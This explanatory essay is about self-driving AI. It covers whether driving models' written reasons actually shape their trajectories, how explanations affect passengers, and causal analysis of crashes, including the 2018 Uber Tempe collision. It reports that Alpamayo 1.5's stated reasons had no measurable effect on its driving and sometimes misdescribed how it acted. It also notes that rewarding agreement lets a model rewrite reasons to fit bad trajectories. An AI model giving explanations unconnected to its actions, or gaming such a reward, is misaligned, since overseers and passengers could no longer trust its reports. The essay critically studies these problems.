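NVIDIA compared 0.5-billion-parameter versions of its model, each given the planned route. The table shows the average distance over six seconds between the human driver's trajectory and the closest of six predicted ones.

| What the model learned to output | Ordinary scenes | Challenging scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Simple actions, then trajectory | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
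| Reason, then trajectory | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

Learning to give reasons reduced the error by about 5 per cent in ordinary scenes and 13 per cent in challenging ones. Learning to name the actions without giving reasons produced a third of that improvement in ordinary scenes and about half in challenging ones. The measure also understates the error a car would face, since it counts only the best of six predictions and a car can follow only one.

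These tests are open-loop, meaning that the model predicts a trajectory for recorded data and its prediction does not affect its next input. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a simulated car, so its driving affects the input it receives next. NVIDIA ran closed-loop tests on 75 difficult 20-second scenarios in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds real scenes from driving logs. The model left the drivable area 35 per cent less often than a baseline and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters with other road users.

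With 75 scenarios, those percentages may be based on few events. If a baseline had close encounters in 20 scenarios, a 25 per cent reduction would mean five fewer, a difference that could be due to chance if each model drove each scenario once. The simulated pedestrians and vehicles also follow their recorded paths, so they don't react to the car. NVIDIA left out events in which the car strayed more than 4 metres from the recorded route, because the images become unreliable there, but those events may include some of the worst driving.

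NVIDIA reports that the model drove successfully on urban roads and took 99 milliseconds to turn input into a trajectory. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 1.4 metres in that time. These results show that the model runs fast enough for a real car, but not how often it crashes.

Reinforcement learning improved the quality of the reasons by 45 per cent, as scored by a large reasoning model, and their agreement with the trajectory by 37 per cent. Some improvement was to be expected, because training rewarded the model for much the same things. Neither number measures whether the reason influenced the trajectory.

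### Changing the text and changing the scene

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested whether a model's stated reason affects its trajectory by replacing that reason with others that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. The test covered two driving models, OpenREAD and Alpamayo 1.5, a later model in NVIDIA's line. The trajectories were nearly identical as long as the model had either the camera images or the record of the car's motion. The inserted reasons had no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5 with any combination of inputs. They influenced OpenREAD slightly, but only without the images.

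The models in this test may have ignored the text because it was absurd, since a car should ignore an instruction to accelerate hard towards a stopped lorry. Changing the scene avoids this problem because the model then writes its own reason for what it sees.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) ran such a test on Alpamayo 1.5. In one case, the changed image led the model to write that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the trajectories stayed about the same. The paper also found real driving events in which the written reason did not reflect how the model reached its action.

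To compare changes, they measure the average distance between the trajectory before and after a change, and divide it by the distance the trajectory moves when they blank out the cameras:

effect = (shift after the change) / (shift after blanking the cameras).

In an invented example, blanking the cameras moves the trajectory by 5 metres on average and a new reason moves it by 1 metre, so the new reason's effect is 20 per cent. The scale measures how much an input matters to one model, but a large effect can make the driving better or worse.

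Swapping the text shows whether the stated reason influences the driving. A reason can be accurate without influencing the driving, just as a speedometer reports a car's speed without changing it. Changing the scene shows whether the reason can be trusted, because an accurate reason should change along with the trajectory. Alpamayo 1.5's text failed the first test and, in the published examples, the second. In *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026), NVIDIA nevertheless promotes the model's explanations as a means of transparency and safety auditing.

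Language does affect some driving models. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gave passengers' instructions to the OpenEMMA model and found that they measurably changed its planned trajectories, by an amount that depended on the wording. *GridDriver* (2026) presents a planner that works from a bird's-eye view of the scene and outputs a trajectory and an explanation. Changes to the language influenced its plans. The planner also ran in real time on a research vehicle, though only open-loop, and the paper reports remaining problems with consistent reasoning and with tying the text to what is in view.

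The difference probably arises because an instruction such as "park behind the van" contains information that isn't in the images. A reason generated by the model is based on images that the trajectory network already receives, so training does little to make the network use the text. If this is right, rewarding agreement more strongly won't solve the problem, but restricting the network's inputs, as CW-Net does, might.

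A stated reason could be useful even if it has no influence on the car's trajectory. If the reason is "yield to the pedestrian" but the trajectory speeds up, the model has produced two conflicting readings of the same scene, and the car could slow down or alert a driver. Rewarding the model for agreement between the two might make such conflicts a less reliable warning, because the model can earn the reward by changing the reason to fit a bad trajectory.

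### The pedestrian who wasn't needed

Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 10 metres per second. The model writes "braking for the pedestrian on the crossing" and plans to stop within five seconds. Engineers edit the pedestrian out of the images, and the model still plans to stop. As with the delivery robot, this one result doesn't prove the reason false, so the engineers run more tests. In this invented example, they get the following results:

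| Test | Pedestrian | Red light | Car's recent motion | Planned speed after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | present | already slowing | 0 m/s |
| 2 | removed | present | already slowing | 0 m/s |
| 3 | removed | removed | already slowing | 0 m/s |
| 4 | removed | removed | steady speed | 10 m/s |

Test 4 suggests that the model planned to stop because the record of the car's motion showed it already slowing down, and the model continued that pattern. After test 2, the red light had seemed the most likely cause. Either the light or the pedestrian might have been enough to stop the car, in which case the stated reason would have been incomplete but not false. However, test 3 shows that the car plans to stop even when both are absent.

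The pedestrian may still have caused the car to start braking two seconds earlier. To find out, the engineers need a fifth test, with the pedestrian present, the light removed and the car's recent motion steady. If the model plans to stop, it does respond to pedestrians, and the written reason was a fair account of the whole manoeuvre. If it plans to continue at 10 metres per second, the car may stop for pedestrians only when something else has already slowed it down. The written reason would then be dangerous, because people would trust the car to stop for pedestrians when it might not.

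If the text in test 2 changes to "clear road, keeping speed" while the car plans to stop, the text doesn't match the trajectory. If the text still mentions the pedestrian, the editing may have left a shadow or a blur, or the model may be describing a person who isn't in the image. The engineers should also remove an irrelevant object of similar size, such as a litter bin, to check that the editing alone doesn't change the plan. They should repeat each test many times because the model's trajectories start from random noise.

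Even then, the result covers one scene. To judge the model, the engineers would need to repeat the tests in many scenes and report how often removing the stated cause changes the plan.

### Feeling safe and being safe

Passengers can't run these tests, so an explanation may reassure them whether or not it is true. In *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza (2022) at Oxford studied how explanations affect passengers. He gave 39 participants rides in a driving simulator, varying how accurately the car recognised its surroundings and how specific its explanations were. One ride had abstract explanations, and two had specific ones and were labelled 5 and 50, probably for the percentage of recognition errors.

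Accuracy and specificity interact, so it makes sense to vary both. If the car mistakes a parked van for a bus, the explanation "stopping for an obstacle" is still true and hides the mistake, while "stopping for a bus" reveals it to anyone looking out of the window. A company that wants calm passengers therefore has a reason to keep its explanations vague, especially if its cars make many mistakes.

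Omeiza measured how safe and how anxious the passengers felt, and whether they wanted to take over. He also recorded their button presses and eye movements. None of these measures shows how likely the car is to crash. If an explanation makes people feel equally safe with 5 and 50 per cent errors, it has made them worse at judging the car. Ideally, perceived safety would fall as errors increase.

The explanations also came from a separate model based on decision trees, which works out a reason after the car has acted. In tests on recorded driving, it predicted the car's action correctly 75 per cent of the time. When such a model gets the action wrong, its reason can't be right either, though a passenger might still find it convincing.

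Atakishiyev (2024), in *Development of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Autonomous Vehicles*, studied how people react to explanations that are sometimes wrong. He showed five traffic scenes to LLaVA, a general model that answers questions about images. It explained the car's actions correctly when asked ordinary questions but incorrectly when asked questions designed to mislead it. Participants judged whether each explanation was correct, then answered questions about how incorrect explanations affected their feelings of safety and comfort. Because they were asked to judge the explanations, participants knew that some could be wrong, but passengers in a robotaxi would have to notice mistakes without that warning.

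In CW-Net's cyclist test, the car's reliable stops reassured the driver until the driver saw the concepts. The driver then trusted the car less but was probably safer, because someone who expects the planner to fail can brake sooner. A robotaxi passenger who learns that the planner ignores cyclists has no brake pedal and can do little except worry or ask the car to stop, so the same explanation may be more useful to the engineers who can fix the planner.

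### Should regulators ask for reasons?

Omeiza argues that explanations would make self-driving cars easier to audit. Europe's data protection law already requires companies to give people information in an intelligible form, but current rules don't specify what a car's explanation has to achieve. According to guidance published by the University of York, the regulations are too general because they set no specific requirements for autonomous driving or for the different people who need explanations.

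A specific requirement could work like the pedestrian example. The regulator would choose scenes that the company had not seen, remove the cause that the car's explanation names and record how often the planned trajectory changes. It would also replace the written reason and check whether the car responds. A company could still sell a car that failed, but it could not present the car's explanations as evidence of safety. During operation, the company could log the reasons and report cases where they conflicted with the driving. (Investigators might use the same logs after a crash.)

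Many people would object that regulators should care about crashes rather than reasons, because a pedestrian is better off with a car that can't explain itself but hits nobody than with one that explains itself and sometimes hits people. Crash counts and test results are also hard to fake with fluent text, whereas Alpamayo 1.5 shows that a model can write sensible reasons that have no measurable influence on its driving. Route Fifty's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (2022) discusses negligence law, under which the question is whether a manufacturer took proper measures to reduce risk, such as testing, audits and monitoring. A manufacturer can do all of these without building a car that explains itself.

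The objection seems right about ordinary driving, where a fleet quickly builds up a long record, but it is weaker for rare events. If a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, the 3/n rule for clean records requires the fleet to drive 300 million miles without a death. A thousand cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would need six years. If a software update changes how the cars drive, the earlier miles may no longer count.

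Statistics also reflect only the conditions in which the cars drove. A perfect record in Las Vegas is little evidence of how the cars would handle snow, or a kind of vehicle that the fleet has never encountered. An explanation can help by showing what a success depended on. In the track tests, the car stopped for cyclists every time, so a count of outcomes would have given it a perfect score. CW-Net showed that the emergency brake was responsible for every one of those stops, which would give a regulator a reason to ask whether that brake is enough at higher speeds or on a wet road.

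However, explanations can also fail in unfamiliar situations. CW-Net learned its concepts from labelled scenes, and its explanations can't mention an overturned trailer if it has no concept for one. Nobody has yet shown that explanations predict failures in new conditions better than a test record does. A regulator could find out by giving two groups of assessors the same test results for a car, and giving one group the car's explanations as well. Both groups would predict how the car would behave in a set of new scenes, and the regulator would then run those scenes and count each group's correct predictions.

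## Finding the cause of a self-driving failure

Crash investigators work backwards from a known outcome, whereas a car that states its reasons does so before anyone knows how the drive will end. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues automate part of the investigators' work for a simulated car in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026). Their program takes one crash, removes obstacles from the scene, and looks for the smallest set of obstacles that still produces the same crash.

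### Searching for a crash

A well-trained car rarely crashes, so the researchers must first find a failure to explain. They can find one through falsification, which searches in simulation for a run that breaks a stated requirement, such as reaching the end of a track without a collision. Unlike formal verification, falsification can't prove that no such run exists, but it needs only the controller's inputs and outputs, so it also works on networks too large to verify.

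Many falsifiers calculate how close each run came to failing. For a car among obstacles, this could be the smallest gap between the car and any obstacle, where zero means a crash. If the gap is 40 centimetres, the falsifier changes the scene, runs it again, and favours changes that shrink the gap.

In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) use a method they call meta-planning. It grows a tree of scenes, each differing from its parent by a small change, such as one more obstacle. The program then recomputes only the part of the drive that the change affects. If a new obstacle is near the end of the track, for instance, the early part of the drive stays the same.

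### What counts as a cause

Under the but-for test, the simplest test of a cause, A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. This test fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. If two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest and either match alone would have burned it down, neither match passes the test.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causality deals with such cases. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews the definition, which in simplified form has three conditions:

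1. A and B both happened.
2. There is some set of other changes after which B depends on A. With those changes made, B still happens if A does, but not if A doesn't.
3. A contains nothing superfluous.

Each arsonist now counts as a cause, because the fire would have depended on that arsonist's match if the other had not dropped one. The full definition also limits the changes allowed in the second condition, so that a backup that never took effect does not count as a cause. For example, if Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have, only her throw is a cause.

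Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a measure of how close an event came to being decisive. Its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it. An event that is not a cause has responsibility 0. In an election won 6–5, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and its responsibility is 1. In one won 11–0, five other votes would have to switch first, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

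Degree of responsibility does not measure guilt. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) gives the example of ten marksmen, only one of whom fires the fatal shot. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others 0. But if none of them knew whose shot would kill, each has a degree of blame of 1/10, which is the responsibility they could have expected to bear.

### Two missed detections

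Suppose a car has a camera and a radar, and both miss a pedestrian. Whether either miss was decisive depends on the braking rule.

| Camera | Radar | Car brakes only if both detect her | Car brakes if either detects her |
|---|---|---|---|
| misses | misses | crash | crash |
| detects | misses | crash | stops |
| misses | detects | crash | stops |
| detects | detects | stops | stops |

If the car needs both sensors to detect her, either miss is enough to cause the crash. The camera's miss fails the but-for test, because a working camera would not have helped while the radar still missed her. But if the radar had detected her, the outcome would have depended on the camera. This dependence requires one other change, so k is 1 and each miss has a responsibility of 1/2. To prevent the crash, engineers would have had to fix both sensors, or fix one and change the rule so that a single detection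 was enough.

If one detection is enough, the crash required both misses. Each miss has responsibility 1, and fixing either sensor would have prevented the crash. The sensor logs are identical in the two cases, so to assign responsibility, investigators also need to know how the software used the readings.

### Removing obstacles one group at a time

Elimelech and colleagues apply these ideas to a car on a curved track with round obstacles. A neural network uses a lidar image to control the car's acceleration and steering. An explanation is a set of obstacles, all of them needed, that produces the same failure when the others are removed. It resembles the formal explanations of a TurtleBot's actions, but it explains a whole drive and comes from simulation runs instead of proofs.

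Three rules keep the explanations sensible. The shape of the track stays fixed. Only obstacles that the car's sensors detected can appear in an explanation, since the car can't have reacted to the others. The failure must be of the same type as the original, here a collision with the same obstacle. Without this third rule, if removing one obstacle made the car hit a different one, the program might wrongly treat the removed obstacle as having played no part in the original crash.

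An exhaustive search tests every combination of the n observed obstacles, which takes 2ⁿ runs. The faster algorithm uses responsibility to decide which obstacles to try first. Suppose the car observed obstacles A, B, C and D and hit C. Either A or B alone would have been enough to make it swerve into C, and D made no difference.

1. The program removes random groups of obstacles and reruns the drive. It keeps the groups whose removal changes the failure, then discards any that contain a smaller such group. With enough samples, {C} and {A, B} remain.
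2. Each obstacle gets a score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining group that contains it, which is an estimate of its responsibility. C scores 1, A and B score 1/2, and D scores 0.
3. The program starts with an empty track and adds obstacles in order of score until the crash returns. C alone is not enough, but C and A are.
4. An optional last step tests every subset of this result in case a smaller one works. None does here.

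The explanation is {A, C}, though {B, C} would be equally good. If the random samples had removed C only together with D, D would also have scored 1/2 and might have been in the explanation until the last step removed it.

### How much work the ranking saves

The team tested the algorithms on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles, that meta-planning had found in a simulator called LiteRacer. They report effort in simulation runs rather than seconds. The table gives medians, and the run counts for the ranked searches include the random samples.

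| Obstacles on the track | Smallest explanation | Exhaustive search | Ranking only, 100 samples | Ranking and last step, 100 samples | Ranking and last step, 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 runs | 105 | 137 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 105 | 177 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 109 | 621 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 109 | 1,261 | 399 |

Ranking alone was quick on the harder tracks, but its explanations had a median of 5 to 9.5 obstacles. When the last step was added, the algorithm found an explanation of the smallest size in every case. With 12 or 15 obstacles and 200 samples, it took about a third as many runs as the exhaustive search. It was slower than the exhaustive search with six obstacles, because only 64 combinations exist and the algorithm had already used 100 runs for sampling. It was also slower with 15 obstacles and 100 samples, probably because poor rankings left too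 many subsets to test in the last step.

In its press release, *Driverless cars are on the rise* (2026), King's College London says the algorithm needs "orders of magnitude less computational effort" than the baseline. This holds only if the sampling runs are left out. With them included, the total number of runs fell by a factor of about ten at best, and only for the oversized explanations.

The explanations are small, and each one includes an obvious obstacle, the one the car hit, because the car must hit the same obstacle. An explanation of size 2 or 3 therefore adds only one or two others. These can still be informative, for example if they show that an obstacle the car passed earlier sent it towards the one it hit.

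A list of obstacles doesn't show which decision went wrong. The network may have misread the lidar image or steered too late. Engineers could replay the drive and change one observation or steering command at a time, but Elimelech and colleagues' method has no variables for events over time. They leave such variables to future work, along with explanations that list what someone would have to remove to prevent the failure. In the example, removing A would not have prevented the crash, because B was still there.

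### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo XC90 running an experimental driving system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, with one human operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's logs include these moments:

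| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | switches between vehicle and unknown | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
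| 2.6 | 45 mph | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The logs show that the sensors detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

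The software kept changing its classification of her, but the logs don't establish that a steady one would have saved her. When the software kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for two readings in a row, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as most vehicles there do. With a longer history of her movement, it might have corrected this prediction, or it might have let the goal it assumed she had override that history.

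Other causes came from Uber's design and supervision. Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. The operator looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash, while her phone streamed a television show. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely checked videos of the remaining operators.

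The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Uber crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. The agency doesn't assign fault. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) models the crash with an equation in which the car changes course if Uber's software, Volvo's braking or the operator acts. None of them did, and any one of them acting would have been enough. On that equation alone, each omission has a degree of responsibility of 1, so the measure doesn't single out the operator.

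### Three rules that prevented hard braking

The last 1.2 seconds show how several causes can hide one another. The software had recognised an emergency, but three design rules stood in the way of hard braking:

- It waited one second before braking, in case of a false alarm.
- It did not brake hard if that could only soften a collision, not prevent it.
- It could increase its braking only gradually, by 5 m/s² each second.

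Uber later dropped the wait before braking, allowed hard braking to soften a collision, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase to 20 m/s² each second. In a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and, with all three changes, would have reached it at a little over 20 mph instead of 39 mph. With the old limit on the increase in braking, it would have arrived at 30 to 35 mph. If Uber had kept either the wait or the rule against hard braking to soften a collision, the car would have slowed only a little.

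Suppose the event to explain is an impact above 25 mph, and the model contains only these three rules. Each rule is enough on its own to produce the event, so a rule becomes decisive only after the other two change, and its responsibility is 1/3. An engineer who changed the rules one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered much. The calculation assumes that the woman would have been in the same place, although a slower car would have given her slightly more time to move.

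### Questions that need a simulator

Investigators could answer some counterfactual questions without a simulator. Police drove the same car at the site under the same lighting, with an officer standing in for the pedestrian, and measured how fast the car could brake. The NTSB used these tests and the car's logs to estimate that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

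Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction to find out whether its emergency braking would have helped. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The results are also near or beyond the system's stated limits. The NTSB says the system worked for pedestrians at car speeds of up to 43 mph and could cut the car's speed by at most 28 mph. The car was travelling at just over 43 mph when the braking would have started.

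Uber replayed the crash with its software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This suggests that the update would have prevented the crash, but it doesn't show which part of the update mattered. Uber had made one change to how the software stored past positions, one to how it predicted crossings and three to how it braked. Testing every combination of these five changes would take only 32 simulations. The King's College algorithm could search these combinations if the engineers replaced its obstacles with software changes.

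### From the replay back to the road

A cause found by replaying a failure in a simulator holds for the real road only if the simulator responds to each change as the road would have. One basic check is to run the original software in the simulator first. If it doesn't repeat the original classification errors and collision, the success of new software there shows little about the Tempe crash.

Even an accurate simulation of the crash may give wrong results when one of its conditions is changed. The woman looked towards the car about a second before impact. If the car had braked earlier, she might have stopped or hurried, but a simulated pedestrian with a fixed path can do neither. Researchers are building more realistic simulated road users. *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026), published by the news site IO+, describes a model that matched human drivers'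 braking and steering choices in three dangerous situations, but all three involved other vehicles.

The strongest check is to make the same change in a real car. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. This test supports Volvo's conclusion where the simulation was weakest, because it used real sensors and brakes. However, a dummy doesn't react to a car either.

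LiteRacer's crashes have not been tested this way. Elimelech and colleagues assume that only the environment varies between runs, so they need only one run for each set of obstacles. A real car with noisy sensors might crash in eight of ten runs with an obstacle in place and in two of ten without it. Engineers would then have to compare crash rates, and the search would need many more runs.

### Turning a cause into a test

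If two obstacles are enough to cause a crash, engineers can keep those two, vary their positions and the shape of the track, and run the falsifier again. This shows whether the fault is limited to one arrangement. After a repair, they should repeat the search, because a network retrained on one crash may still fail in a similar arrangement.

For Tempe, a useful safety property would not depend on the software recognising a pedestrian. In the form of a verification query, it could be:

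- P: an object has been moving towards the car's lane for the last second and will be in the car's way if it continues. Its classification can take any value and change at any step.
- Q: the planner neither slows down nor steers clear.

No current verifier could check this for a complete driving system. Engineers could instead test it with recorded and simulated objects, or try to prove it for a small planner that receives positions and speeds. Such a proof would not cover objects that the sensors miss.

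Some causes, such as an inattentive driver, need a different kind of test. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Engineers can test the camera alert by measuring how often it sounds when it should and how quickly drivers look up.

Every new braking rule also needs a test for false alarms, which were Uber's reason for the one-second wait. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the wait, but by then the company was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.
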